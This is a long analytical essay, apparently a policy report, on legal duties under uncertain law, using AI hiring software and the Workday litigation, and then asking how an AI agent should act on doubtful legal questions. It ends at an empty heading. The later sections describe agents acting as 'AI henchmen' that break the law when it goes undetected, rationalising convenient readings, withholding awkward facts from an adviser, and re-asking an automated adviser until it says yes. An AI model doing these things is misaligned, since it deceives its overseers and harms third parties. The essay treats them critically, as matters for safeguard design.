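A confidence threshold alone would have given Anthropic an unreliable answer in 2021. Lawmakers can also require a company to write down its legal reasoning before it acts, tell the authorities about its doubts, or pay for any harm whether or not its guess about the law was right. How well each duty works depends on who is harmed and who finds out.

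A retail chain with shops in Illinois and California receives 10,000 job applications a year and uses AI software to choose which ones its managers read. The applicants include 4,000 people aged 40 or older, whom federal law protects from age discrimination. The software forwards applications from 30 per cent of the younger applicants and 20 per cent of the older ones. Nobody intended this difference, and the software is not given applicants' ages, but it favours recent qualifications.

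If the screening tool passed on applications from both groups at the overall rate of 26 per cent, managers would read 1,040 applications from older people instead of 800. The chain hires one in ten of the applicants its managers read about, so the 240 missing applications mean that about 24 older people a year miss out on a job. At $25,000 each in lost pay, the harm is $600,000 a year.

### Whether the screening is lawful

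US law can treat a neutral-looking practice as discrimination if it has a disparate impact, meaning it falls much more heavily on one group, even if nobody intended that. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* sets out the usual steps in such a case. Applicants must first show that a specific practice has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served it as well with less effect on the group. In age cases, the employer can more easily defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

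Judges disagree about whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring such a claim about age. The full benches of two federal appeals courts, including the one that covers Illinois, have held that applicants can't. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, held that they can (HR Dive, 2026), partly because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, has long held that view.

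Her ruling came in *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading US case on AI in hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its software rejected him more than 100 times. Workday says its tools look only at qualifications and that its customers make the decisions. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to stop them from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear the request in March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

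The chain's lawyer might be 95 per cent sure that the Illinois screening would survive a federal age claim. Illinois also bars employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination, and the lawyer might put the chance of surviving a claim under that law at 74 per cent. If the two outcomes are independent, the screening has about a 70 per cent chance of being lawful in Illinois. The lawyer might put the chance that it is lawful in California at 45 per cent. These figures are invented, but a real lawyer would have to make similar estimates.

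### A minimum level of confidence

With a threshold of 50 per cent, the chain could use the software in Illinois but not in California. It would have to get an estimate for each place and change or drop the software wherever the estimate was too low. The regulator would learn the estimate only if it investigated later, when the chain would have a strong incentive to claim it had been high.

The chain could also ask several lawyers and keep the highest estimate. If honest estimates for California are spread evenly between 25 and 65 per cent, the chance of getting a figure above 50 is 38 per cent with one lawyer and 76 per cent with three. Or the chain could ask a narrower question. An opinion on Illinois that covered only the federal age law would give an accurate figure of 95 per cent but leave out the state law that the chain is more likely to break. Even without such tricks, legal advice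 tends to drift towards what clients want, as it has in tax.

In Raskolnikov's model, rational firms mostly choose positions with a better than even chance of success when the regulator can see what they are doing. A 50 per cent threshold would therefore change little for those firms. It would matter most where firms are not observed, but there nobody would check their estimates of success.

### A written analysis before acting

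Before switching software on, a deployer with a duty to write an analysis must record what the software does, what tests showed and why it thinks the use is lawful. The record makes it harder to invent a justification afterwards, and an investigating regulator can, in principle, read it.

In practice, a US company can keep much of such a file secret, because attorney-client privilege protects communications made to get legal advice. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that in May 2026 a magistrate judge in the Workday case held that the privilege also protected the company's tests for bias. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not given the results to a regulator. The judge also held that Workday did not waive the privilege by publishing a fact sheet mentioning that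 it tests for bias. A company can therefore advertise its testing without disclosing the results. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend running such tests under a lawyer's direction.

The ruling is reasonable as a protection for frank legal advice, but a duty to analyse would achieve little if every company could withhold the analysis. The law would need to let the regulator demand the test results and the facts while keeping the lawyer's advice private.

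Honest tests can mislead too. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) mentions Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit overall and still systematically screen out Black applicants. To see how this can happen, suppose 500 older and 500 younger people apply for each of two jobs. For cashier jobs, a tool passes 40 per cent of the older applicants and 30 per cent of the younger ones. For manager jobs, it passes 10 per cent of the older applicants and 20 per cent of the younger ones. The tool passes 250 people from each group in total, so an audit of the totals finds no bias, even though older applicants for manager jobs pass at half the rate of younger ones. A company that can choose how to combine the figures can usually find a way that makes its tool look fairer.

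Testing for bias among real applicants also requires access to their data. CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that Workday's contract gives ownership of applicant data to its customers, and the same judge held that Workday could not be made to produce it. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert could not analyse age. The duty to test therefore has to fall on employers, or the law has to make them share their data with the developer.

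Colorado's 2024 law would have required impact assessments from deployers, but the state dropped the requirement before it took effect. A federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026), and the state replaced the law in May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new version, mostly in force from January 2027, has no impact assessments and no explicit duty of care, though companies must keep certain records for three years. Goodwin expects many companies to test their systems anyway, as a defense against discrimination claims. That seems plausible, but since the Workday ruling they have good reason to run those tests through their lawyers.

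### Telling the authorities

Under a disclosure duty, the chain must tell a regulator that the legality of its screening is in doubt, and why. The regulator then learns of a legal question it might otherwise have missed. Disclosure works fairly well in tax because the IRS both receives the disclosure and collects the money if the taxpayer is wrong.

The chain would most naturally report to the EEOC, which backed Mobley's claims in a brief to the court. But Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says that the agency had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, even before an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give disparate impact low priority. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips expects few or no new federal cases of this kind, and more from state agencies and private plaintiffs. The chain could probably tell the EEOC everything at little risk,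 but doing so would not get the 24 people jobs.

Companies can also disclose so much that nobody reads it. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If each filed a ten-page form, the regulator would receive more than 115,000 pages and would not know which to read first.

Voluntary disclosure may even be a mistake. Workday was able to keep its bias tests secret partly because it had never given them to a regulator, but the judge ordered it to hand over documents on its own workforce that it had prepared for federal agencies. A careful lawyer would tell the chain to disclose nothing voluntarily. Lawmakers could shield disclosures from plaintiffs, but then the people with the strongest reason to sue would lose the best evidence.

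The alternative is to inform the applicants, as Colorado's new law requires. A company must tell people that it uses such software. If the software materially influences a decision against someone, the company must also describe the decision and the software's part in it, and explain how to find out more. This informs the right person, but a rejected applicant cannot tell from one letter that the software advances 30 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, so publishing those rates would help more.

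### Penalties that depend on confidence and disclosure

A lawmaker can combine these duties, as US tax law does, by reducing the penalty for a company that had a strong legal position or disclosed a weak one. Suppose that all the applicants are in California and that a court finds the screening unlawful after a year. The chain would owe $600,000 in lost pay, plus a penalty of the same size if its position had less than a 50 per cent chance of success and it had not disclosed that position. With a 45 per cent chance, it would owe $1.2 million in total, or $600,000 if it had disclosed the position.

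Federal age discrimination law already includes half of this scheme. It doubles lost pay if the employer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly ignored the possibility, but not if the employer made an honest mistake about an unsettled question. It gives employers no credit for disclosure.

With penalties of this kind, the regulator sees the company's position only after something has gone wrong, and must then work out what the company believed. This rewards companies for not investigating, because a chain that never compared the two groups can truthfully say it did not know about the gap. The best fix is probably to treat a missing analysis as the weakest possible position. The penalty for silence must also be large enough to offset the chance that nobody notices, which is high in cases involving rejected job applicants.

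Colorado instead gives companies a chance to fix violations of its new law. The attorney general must normally allow 60 days, and a court can consider a successful fix when it sets the penalty. Companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose the 60 days. This approach is sensible for a missing notice, which a company can send late, but it would be a poor way to deal with biased screening. The chain would receive about 1,600 more applications in 60 days, and it could not easily give a job to someone it had already turned down.

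### Relying on advice in good faith

The chain could also have a defence if it asked a competent adviser, supplied all the facts and followed the advice. This part of a graded duty shows a regulator the most, because a company that relies on legal advice in court usually has to disclose it, along with other advice on the same subject. A chain that consulted three lawyers and followed the most optimistic one would therefore risk having to disclose the other two opinions if it used the defence.

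A company could choose an adviser with an interest in the answer. Many employers have only the software supplier's word that a tool is fair. A lawyer quoted by Sellers says that the EEOC holds employers liable for their suppliers' mistakes, so they should check tools even if the supplier calls them "bias-free". Federal employment law has a narrow good-faith defence for employers who relied on a written interpretation from the EEOC.

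A complete defence would leave the 24 people with nothing because a lawyer made a reasonable mistake. In tax law, good advice can spare a taxpayer the penalty but not the tax. The chain's legal advice should likewise protect it from extra penalties but not from paying for the lost wages.

### Where in an AI system's life a duty can attach

The duties described so far fall on a company that is about to use a system. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, lists four activities on which lawmakers could place a duty to ensure that AI agents follow the law: developing, possessing, deploying and using an agent. In the paper, "deploying" means making an agent available to others, so the retail chain is a user and the company that sells the software is a deployer. The paper is about agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert, but the list also works for hiring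 software.

| Activity | Example of a duty | What it would mean for the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Developing | Take reasonable care that the agent follows the law | The developer tests for bias before selling it |
| Possessing | Do not knowingly keep an agent that does not follow the law, with some exceptions | The developer may keep a biased version only for research |
| Deploying | Strict liability if the agent does not follow the law | The seller is liable however careful it was |
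| Using | Liability for knowingly using such an agent | The chain is liable once it has seen the 30 and 20 per cent figures |

Lawmakers could pair the activities and the levels of fault differently, and they must also choose when to enforce each duty. After an agent breaks the law, courts could treat using an agent that was not built to follow the law as automatic proof of carelessness. They could award punitive damages against reckless developers, or a regulator could impose fines even when nobody was hurt. Before release, a regulator could require a minimum score on a test of whether the agent follows the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think checks before release suit developers better than private users, because developers are few and can bear the cost more easily. They favor such checks most for government agents, and they warn that a badly designed approval system for private agents could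 seriously harm innovation and personal liberty.

They doubt that liability after the event is enough when the stakes are high. Illegal behaviour by an agent can be hard to detect, it can be hard to prove what caused the harm, and some defendants cannot pay or are immune. The Workday case illustrates problems of detection and proof. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the age claim. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not.

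These duties suit unclear law better than they first appear to, because they depend on how the agent was designed. O'Keefe and colleagues expect even a law-following agent to break the law occasionally, so a developer would not be at fault merely because a court later rejected one of the agent's close calls. But "law-following" is a vague standard, and requiring a minimum test score does not resolve the vagueness, because examiners can mark only questions with known answers. An agent could score 99 per cent and still have no reliable way to decide whether the federal age law protects applicants in California.

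Some scholars would instead hold a company liable for its AI agent's actions as an employer is liable for an employee's. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the employer is liable only if the employee has done something wrong, so an agent would need legal duties that it could break. Courts could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, but he thinks this comparison will become strained when agents can copy themselves or deal with hundreds of people at once.

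A federal court in California has let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which makes hiring software. Judge Lin accepted that Workday could plausibly be an "agent" of its customers in the ordinary legal sense, because they had handed over part of the job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In June 2026 she held that under California law the company would be directly liable for its own conduct, whatever its customers' liability, even towards applicants in other states (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). That ruling decided only that the claims could go ahead.

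Colorado's new law divides responsibility by fault. The developer is liable for discrimination if a company used the system as intended and the system materially influenced the decision. The deployer is liable for its own decisions and for unintended uses. Goodwin says the law also voids contracts that shift this liability. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the bill's sponsors describe a narrower ban on indemnity for liability that comes solely from a party's own actions. A developer therefore has reason to define the intended use narrowly. If its manual says that a manager must read every application, a company that lets the software reject applicants by itself has probably taken on most of the risk.

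### Where the comparison with tax breaks down

Graded duties work in US tax partly because a taxpayer faces one main authority in a dispute and has a large stock of rulings to weigh. AI law lacks both features. In AI hiring, a company could face the EEOC, state agencies or thousands of applicants, and the leading case has produced no ruling on discrimination in nearly four years.

Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply to it. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this "odd", because its apparent logic would subject the company to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world". A developer that sells one product everywhere does face something like that. If its product had a 90 per cent chance of being lawful in each of five legal systems, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of its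 being lawful in all five would be only 59 per cent. Courts often follow each other's reasoning, so the combined probability would probably be higher, but anyone who sets a minimum probability of lawfulness has to specify whether it applies to each legal system separately or to all of them together.

A taxpayer who guesses wrong can also repay the government in full with interest. The people an AI system harms are usually outsiders who never agreed to the risk and may not know about it, and there may be many of them. A Workday witness testified that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024, according to Dayton's BIN 1340 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). At that scale, software that wrongly rejected one application in a thousand would affect 356,000 applications a year.

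A simple calculation shows why this should raise the threshold. Let B be the benefit of an activity if it is lawful, H the harm that nobody can repair if it is unlawful, and p the probability that it is lawful. Going ahead is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means that:

p > H / (B + H)

Suppose the benefit is $300,000. If the irreparable harm is $75,000, as it might be when the company can repay most of the loss, the threshold is 20 per cent. If money could make up only half of the chain's $600,000 in lost wages, the irreparable harm would be $300,000 and the threshold 50 per cent. For a system that might do $2.7 million of irreparable harm, the threshold would be 90 per cent. The formula is crude because it counts an applicant's loss of a job only if the law does, though the applicant suffers the same loss whichever way the court rules. But it suggests that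 no single percentage borrowed from tax would suit AI in general.

The tax principle that carries over best is that advisers may not rely on the chance that a return won't be audited. Likewise, a company estimating its legal position should not count on the chance that no rejected applicant will ever work out what happened.

### Strict liability with insurance

The strongest alternative is to make the company strictly liable for the harm its system causes, whatever its lawyers advised, and to require insurance that ensures it can pay. The company then needs no legal-risk threshold, legal opinion or good-faith defence, and it has a direct reason to reduce harm.

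Suppose the supplier offers the chain a version of the software that halves the gap between the two age groups, for an extra $100,000 a year. This version is worth buying because it would prevent $300,000 of harm a year. But if all the applicants were in Illinois, where the chain has a 30 per cent chance of losing, the better version would save the chain only $90,000 a year on average, so the chain would not buy it. The actual saving would be much smaller, since few rejected applicants sue. Under strict liability, with every applicant compensated, the chain would save $300,000 a year and would buy the better version whatever it thought about the law.

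Strict liability doesn't remove all the legal uncertainty. An employer that reads 2,600 of 10,000 applications must turn away the other 7,400, and it cannot owe all of them damages. Someone still has to define which rejections count as harm, and the dispute over whether the age law covers applicants is partly about that. Strict liability is easier to apply to leaked personal data or a crashed website, where people largely agree on what counts as damage. It also does nothing about harm that goes unnoticed.

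Participants in the workshop that O'Keefe and colleagues describe pointed out that liability makes insured companies safer only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help to reduce it. In cybersecurity, which may be the closest comparison, insurance does not seem to have improved security practices much. Insurers are starting to sell policies for AI, but it is unclear whether they will get enough data to reward safer customers. They also depend on claims being more or less independent, but if thousands of employers use the same software, one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once.

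Strict liability works badly on small companies without insurance because they can lose no more than their assets. A developer with $5 million in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million in harm would pay $50,000 on average for a risk that costs other people $1 million on average. Colorado's split of responsibility has a similar weakness because it rules out joint liability, under which either party can be made to pay the full damages. If a court blamed the developer for 60 per cent of the chain's $600,000 and the developer was bankrupt, the applicants would recover only $240,000.

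The remaining objection is that companies would abandon useful systems, because they would pay for all the harm but not be paid for all the benefits. If the software is worth $500,000 a year to the chain and another $300,000 to good applicants whom tired managers used to overlook, and it does $600,000 of harm, society gains $200,000 by keeping it. But the chain would lose $100,000, so it would switch the software off. Ordinary discrimination law avoids some of this through the business defence, although that brings back the legal uncertainty. There is also a moral objection, since most people think an employer should not be allowed to discriminate even if it pays for the harm. That is why courts can order an employer to stop as well as to compensate.

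### Combining the duties

Lawmakers don't have to choose just one of these designs. Turk argues in *A Portfolio Approach to Policymaking Uncertainty* that when nobody can predict how well a rule will work, using several overlapping rules is better than searching for the best one, much as investors spread their money over many shares. He accepts that each extra rule imposes costs on officials and companies.

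As with shares, overlapping safeguards protect less when they tend to fail together. Suppose an employer's own tests miss 40 per cent of biased tools and private lawsuits miss 70 per cent. If the failures are independent, 28 per cent of biased tools escape both. But if the employer's lawyers keep the tests secret, applicants lack the evidence to sue, and both safeguards fail on the same tools.

For the retail chain, the most promising approach is probably to require it to publish the rates at which its software advances older and younger applicants for each type of job, in a form that privilege does not cover, and to make it liable for lost pay regardless of the quality of its legal advice. Extra penalties would then apply only if it skipped the tests or concealed the results. The chain's lawyer could still estimate its chance of winning in California, but the applicants' protection would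 no longer depend on that estimate. A confidence threshold makes more sense for harms that money can't repair, since compensation would come too late.

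## When an AI system may act on a doubtful legal question

Even with these duties on developers and deployers, the market research firm's agent must still decide whether to collect the retailer's pages tonight. It needs a way to judge whether this is lawful and some idea of how sure it must be before it starts.

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt their user more than help. A henchman would still avoid many illegal acts, because a victim might trace them to the user and sue. It would differ from a law-following agent mainly when an illegal act was unlikely to be discovered.

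An instruction to refuse illegal orders gives an AI agent enough guidance when an order is clearly illegal, but not when the law is in doubt. The open research questions that O'Keefe and colleagues list include how the agent should judge legality and how strictly it should comply.

### Reading the law or predicting the courts

An agent could read the statutes and cases and act on its own conclusion. This works for any question, even one that no court has considered. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent might reach "radically unorthodox" conclusions and could threaten the stability of the legal order by acting on them.

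Suppose the firm's agent concludes that copyright law overrides every website's ban on automated collection. This view is defensible, since judges have ruled both ways. A law professor who published it would change very little, but an agent that acted on it would ignore such bans on every website it visited, including those a court would enforce.

An agent's good faith is also hard to check when it relies on its own reading of the law. An agent trained to finish tasks may tend to find the interpretation that lets it finish, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that outsiders need some way to tell an honest effort from a rationalisation. Someone must also choose a method of interpretation. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law-following AI should be a textualist, who relies on the ordinary meaning of the words, or a purposivist, who asks what lawmakers were trying to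 achieve. American judges disagree about this, and a developer that picked one method would be picking it for all its customers.

The alternative is to predict how a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues find this more intuitively appealing because it ties the agent to a human authority that already settles disputes. An agent can use Holmes's method to decide what to do without accepting his theory of what law is. Based on the evidence on judgment prediction, the agent's forecasts would be good for clear questions and much weaker for close ones.

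### What a forecast may not count

An agent that only predicted the outcome of a lawsuit could factor in its own power to influence it. O'Keefe and colleagues would forbid the agent from assuming that it could bribe or intimidate judges or jurors, illegally hide evidence, commit perjury or persuade the president to pardon it. These acts might change who wins without affecting whether the conduct in dispute was legal.

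If a court would rule against the firm 40 per cent of the time after seeing the agent's full logs, but 15 per cent of the time after seeing logs with the worst nights deleted, the agent must use 40 per cent as its estimate of the legal risk.

O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 1* (2022), an early sketch of law-following AI, proposes that an agent facing a doubtful legal question imagine an idealised dispute in which everyone knows all the relevant facts and both sides have equally good lawyers. Otherwise, a very capable agent might rate a weak position highly because it could out-argue any human opponent. O'Keefe would also have the agent ignore procedural details, such as whether a particular court could hear the case. But the agent would still have to choose whose law to apply. Web scraping, for example, may be lawful under one court's precedents and unlawful under another's.

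Federal judges already make predictions under this kind of restraint. When citizens of different states sue each other in federal court over a matter of state law, the judge must apply that state's law under *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938). If the state's highest court has not settled the point, the judge makes an "Erie guess" about how it would rule. She can base the guess on that court's earlier decisions, but clearly not on a belief that the justice with the deciding vote takes bribes.

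Judges are sometimes influenced by things that are neither corrupt nor legal reasons, such as sympathy. In the car accident experiment, most federal judges avoided applying a damages cap to a sympathetic plaintiff, even when the rule required it. A good forecaster would take this into account, but an Erie guess presumably would not, because sympathy is not part of the state's law. For an agent deciding whether it may act, a forecast that leaves out such influences seems better. Otherwise the agent could take more liberties with people whom judges tend to dislike. Leaving them out would also make it less of a problem that language models tend to predict the "official story", in which judges simply apply the law.

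### Questions no court will hear

Predicting how a court would rule makes little sense if no court will ever decide the question. Courts will never decide many questions about the legal rules that bind the US executive branch, because nobody has the right to sue or because courts decline to rule. Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel answer many of these questions instead.

This gap is serious because O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following AI is strongest in government. An agent that assumed an action was legal whenever no court would stop it would be useless as a check on officials. If the agent adopted the opinions of the government's own lawyers, it would be a weak check, since the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. But if it followed its own reading over the president's, it might intrude on that authority. O'Keefe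 and colleagues raise this last problem and leave it open.

Private disputes have a milder version of the same problem. If one night's collection costs the retailer $3 in server time, a sensible retailer won't sue. The agent can still predict how a court would rule if it did, because courts have decided similar cases with larger sums at stake. Such predictions are much harder for a question about the president's war powers, on which courts have issued few rulings.

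### Asking before acting

The agent could also refer the question to someone else, which O'Keefe's 2022 sketch makes part of its ordinary procedure:

1. If the act is clearly illegal, the agent does not do it.
2. If the act may be illegal, the agent gives a legal adviser all the relevant information without slanting it, gets an opinion on the likely legal consequences, weighs them against the benefit to its user and then decides.
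3. Otherwise, the agent goes ahead.

The adviser, whom O'Keefe calls the "Counselor", could be a human lawyer at first and later another AI system, or a separate step in the agent's own reasoning.

The procedure depends on the agent noticing that the law is unclear. O'Keefe warns against training methods that reward ignorance of the law, because an agent that never looks for legal problems never has to stop. He also points out that an agent seeking approval has a reason to leave out awkward facts. The retail chain did something similar when it consulted three lawyers and kept the most favourable opinion, but an agent could ask an automated adviser the same question in many different ways at almost no cost. If each version independently had a 20 per cent chance of getting a mistaken "yes", ten versions would have an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one. A developer could limit this by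 recording every question and binding the agent to the first answer.

It also matters whom the agent asks. The firm can tell its agent what data to collect, but its approval cannot make illegal collection legal. The retailer's permission could make it legal, at least with respect to claims the retailer itself might bring. A lawyer can only reduce the doubt about whether the collection is legal. Asking the user "Shall I go ahead?" therefore does little to resolve the legal question unless the user is competent to answer it.

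Asking human lawyers about every doubtful legal question would be slow and expensive. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it would dramatically reduce an agent's efficiency and make their proposal much less attractive. The agent therefore needs to know which questions are worth asking.

### How sure the agent must be

The retail chain's formula works here too, with B as the benefit of a lawful act, H as the net harm of an illegal one and p now as the probability that the act is illegal. The expected value of acting is:

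(1 − p) × B − p × H

This is positive when:

p < B / (B + H)

Suppose the retailer's data is worth $1,000 to the firm (B), and collecting it illegally would do $9,000 of harm (H). The agent should then collect the data only if the chance of illegality is below 10 per cent. It should count the harm in full even if the retailer would probably never notice, just as US tax advisers may not take into account the chance that a return won't be audited.

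We can calculate the value of legal advice from the same figures. At p = 5 per cent, an agent that acts at once gains 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.50, on average. An agent with a perfect answer would collect the data only if that was lawful, and would gain 0.95 on average. The answer is therefore worth 0.45, or $450. Above the 10 per cent limit, an agent without advice would refuse, but advice may allow it to do a lawful job.

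| Chance that the act is illegal | Best choice without advice | Expected value without advice | Expected value with a perfect answer | What the answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Act | $990 | $999 | $9 |
| 5% | Act | $500 | $950 | $450 |
| 10% | Either | $0 | $900 | $900 |
| 40% | Refuse | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| 90% | Refuse | $0 | $100 | $100 |

A legal answer is worth most when the chance of illegality is at the limit, where the agent has no reason to prefer either choice. If a perfect answer cost $300, the agent should ask whenever the chance of illegality was between about 3 and 70 per cent. If an automated adviser charged $1, the agent should ask about almost everything.

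Real advice is less reliable. Suppose a lawyer gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the job is lawful. At p = 5 per cent, an agent that acted only on a "yes" would do 76 lawful jobs and 1 illegal one in every 100, and give up 19 lawful ones. This policy is worth an average of $670 a job, so the lawyer's advice is worth only $170, and the agent should not pay $300 for it. When the outcome depends on which judge hears the case, no lawyer can give a perfectly reliable answer.

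The formula assumes that the agent can put a value on the benefit and the harm. This is a weakness because the firm gets the benefit and the retailer suffers the harm, so an agent loyal to the firm could easily overstate the benefit and understate the harm.

### Weighing the law or treating it as a limit

Under the formula, a big enough benefit can justify almost any legal risk. If the data were worth $1 million and the harm were still $9,000, the limit would rise from 10 to 99 per cent. O'Keefe's 2022 procedure partly shares this feature. The agent refuses clearly illegal acts before weighing anything, but a big enough benefit can justify any other act. He defends weighing by arguing that an agent that aimed only to minimise lawbreaking would be too cautious to be useful.

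O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) treat the law as a limit on an AI agent's loyalty to its user, so the agent refuses an illegal act however much the user would gain. They are still open to letting an agent run some legal risk, partly because it can be difficult to predict how a law will apply. The limit therefore needs a maximum acceptable probability that an act is illegal, and this maximum should not rise with the user's gain. If it were 10 per cent, the agent would refuse to collect data when doing so had a 15 per cent chance of being illegal, whether the data was worth $1,000 or $1 million.

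A fixed limit on legal risk can lead to bad decisions in emergencies. Suppose a hospital's agent must send an unconscious patient's records to a doctor in another country, and there is a 15 per cent chance that this breaks a privacy law. Most people would want the agent to send them. Legal systems often have defences for emergencies, so an agent that knew the law well might put the risk below 15 per cent, but it would be unwise to rely on every legislature having provided one. It seems better for the agent to ignore the user's profit but still count serious harm to other people, whether from acting or from not acting.

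In a 2020 discussion on an online forum, one participant suggested a much lower limit, under which an AI system could take an action only if the probability of breaking any law was less than one in 10,000. Different groups of laws could have different limits, depending on the severity of the penalties. The limits would apply whether or not anyone caught the system breaking the law. A reader of O'Keefe's post similarly suggested that an AI system should never consider illegal acts, just as a chess program never considers illegal moves.

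Under the formula, a limit of 0.0001 (0.01 per cent) is right when the harm is 9,999 times the benefit. That might suit an act that could kill someone, but it would be absurd for a breach of a website's terms. No legal forecast is that precise either, because checking whether a forecaster's 0.01 per cent was really 0.1 per cent would take tens of thousands of decided cases.

The result would also depend on what counts as one action. If the agent makes 10,000 page requests in a night, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being illegal, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is illegal. If the whole night counts as one action, each request must be about 10,000 times safer than if it were judged separately. The participant's alternative, a limit on the expected number of broken laws, partly avoids this problem, but someone still has to set the period over which the agent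 adds them up.

### A million copies

A lawyer who misreads the law harms a limited number of clients. A developer may run a million copies of one AI system, so the damage from a mistake depends on whether the copies face the same question.

If a million agents each face a separate, unrelated legal question and p is 10 per cent, the limit in the example, about 100,000 of their acts will be illegal, almost certainly between 99,000 and 101,000. If they all face the same question, such as whether they may collect public pages against a website's terms, either none of the acts is illegal or all million are. The formula gives the same advice in both cases because the average number of illegal acts is still 100,000.

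| Situation | Probability | Illegal acts | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million separate questions | Almost certain | About 100,000 | About $0 |
| One question, and the acts are lawful | 90% | None | $1 billion |
| One question, and the acts are illegal | 10% | 1 million | −$9 billion |

Few developers could pay $9 billion, and insurers struggle with claims that all arrive at once, so much of the harm would go uncompensated. That is a reason to require more legal certainty before an agent does something its other copies are also doing, even if each act is small.

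Shared questions also have an advantage, because one answer serves every copy. At p = 5 per cent, a perfect answer is worth $450 to one agent and $450 million to a million of them, so the developer should commission a $50,000 legal opinion even though no agent doing a $1,000 job would. Escalation would work better if agents sent common questions to one place, where the developer could get an answer and pass it on. The developer has to watch for these questions, because one copy usually cannot see how many others are asking the same thing.

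A developer could also start with a few copies. If 1,000 copies collected pages while the rest waited, the possible harm would fall from $9 billion to $9 million. A court might take years to rule, but website owners would probably complain much sooner, and their complaints would show what they would sue over.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers already give their models written policies on the law. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. The highest-ranking rules, called "root", override anything a customer says. OpenAI says they mostly forbid things, including behaviour that could violate laws. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises an earlier edition's rule as a ban on illegal activity, covering both producing illegal content and directly taking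 illegal actions.

This approach treats the law as a fixed limit and assigns no probabilities to legal outcomes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates to the *Model Spec*, in December 2025 and August 2026, but mention no change on unclear law. The closest guidance covers other kinds of doubt. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. If it is unsure what the user wants, it should keep irreversible costs low and ask before doing anything potentially costly. Longer tasks need an agreed scope, including when the model must stop for approval. OpenAI also warns that asking too often could teach users to approve everything automatically, a drawback of escalation that the formula leaves out.

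One of OpenAI's worked examples shows how easily a doubtful legal question can be overlooked despite a rule against illegal acts. A user in Brooklyn wants an advertisement for a roommate. OpenAI says the assistant should leave out a request for "no white people" but include one for "no parents". But US housing law also forbids advertisements that discriminate against families with children. It is less clear whether that law covers people choosing a roommate. The Ninth Circuit held in 2012 that it does not, but Brooklyn is outside its jurisdiction. OpenAI may well be right about the advertisement, but it discusses both requests as matters of hate and abuse and does not raise housing law.

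Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgment. Anthropic wants Claude to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes following relevant laws, and to weigh the rule of law along with other values. A short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make biological weapons, applies only when Claude knows it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks that quite likely. The document gives no numerical threshold and leaves less certain cases to Claude's general judgment. Anthropic also wants Claude's conscience to act as a backstop where the letter of the law would permit something terrible, so an unclear law does not automatically give Claude permission to act. The document also notes that copies of one model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound.

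The two policies could lead to different results for the market research firm. A model that strictly followed OpenAI's rule would have to classify the collection as either legal or illegal. Claude could reasonably collect the public pages slowly, leave the customer pages alone and tell the firm about the terms. The second approach suits unclear law better, but it is harder for outsiders to predict or check.

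OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models not to report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. OpenAI rules out acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality", although its human reviewers may refer serious threats to the police. Anthropic says that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough for unauthorised whistleblowing. An agent that thinks its user is breaking the law may therefore object or refuse, but it can escalate only to the people it works for. This limit is sensible while models can be wrong about the law, but it is another reason why escalation is a weak safeguard against a user who is breaking the law.

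### How models behave in practice

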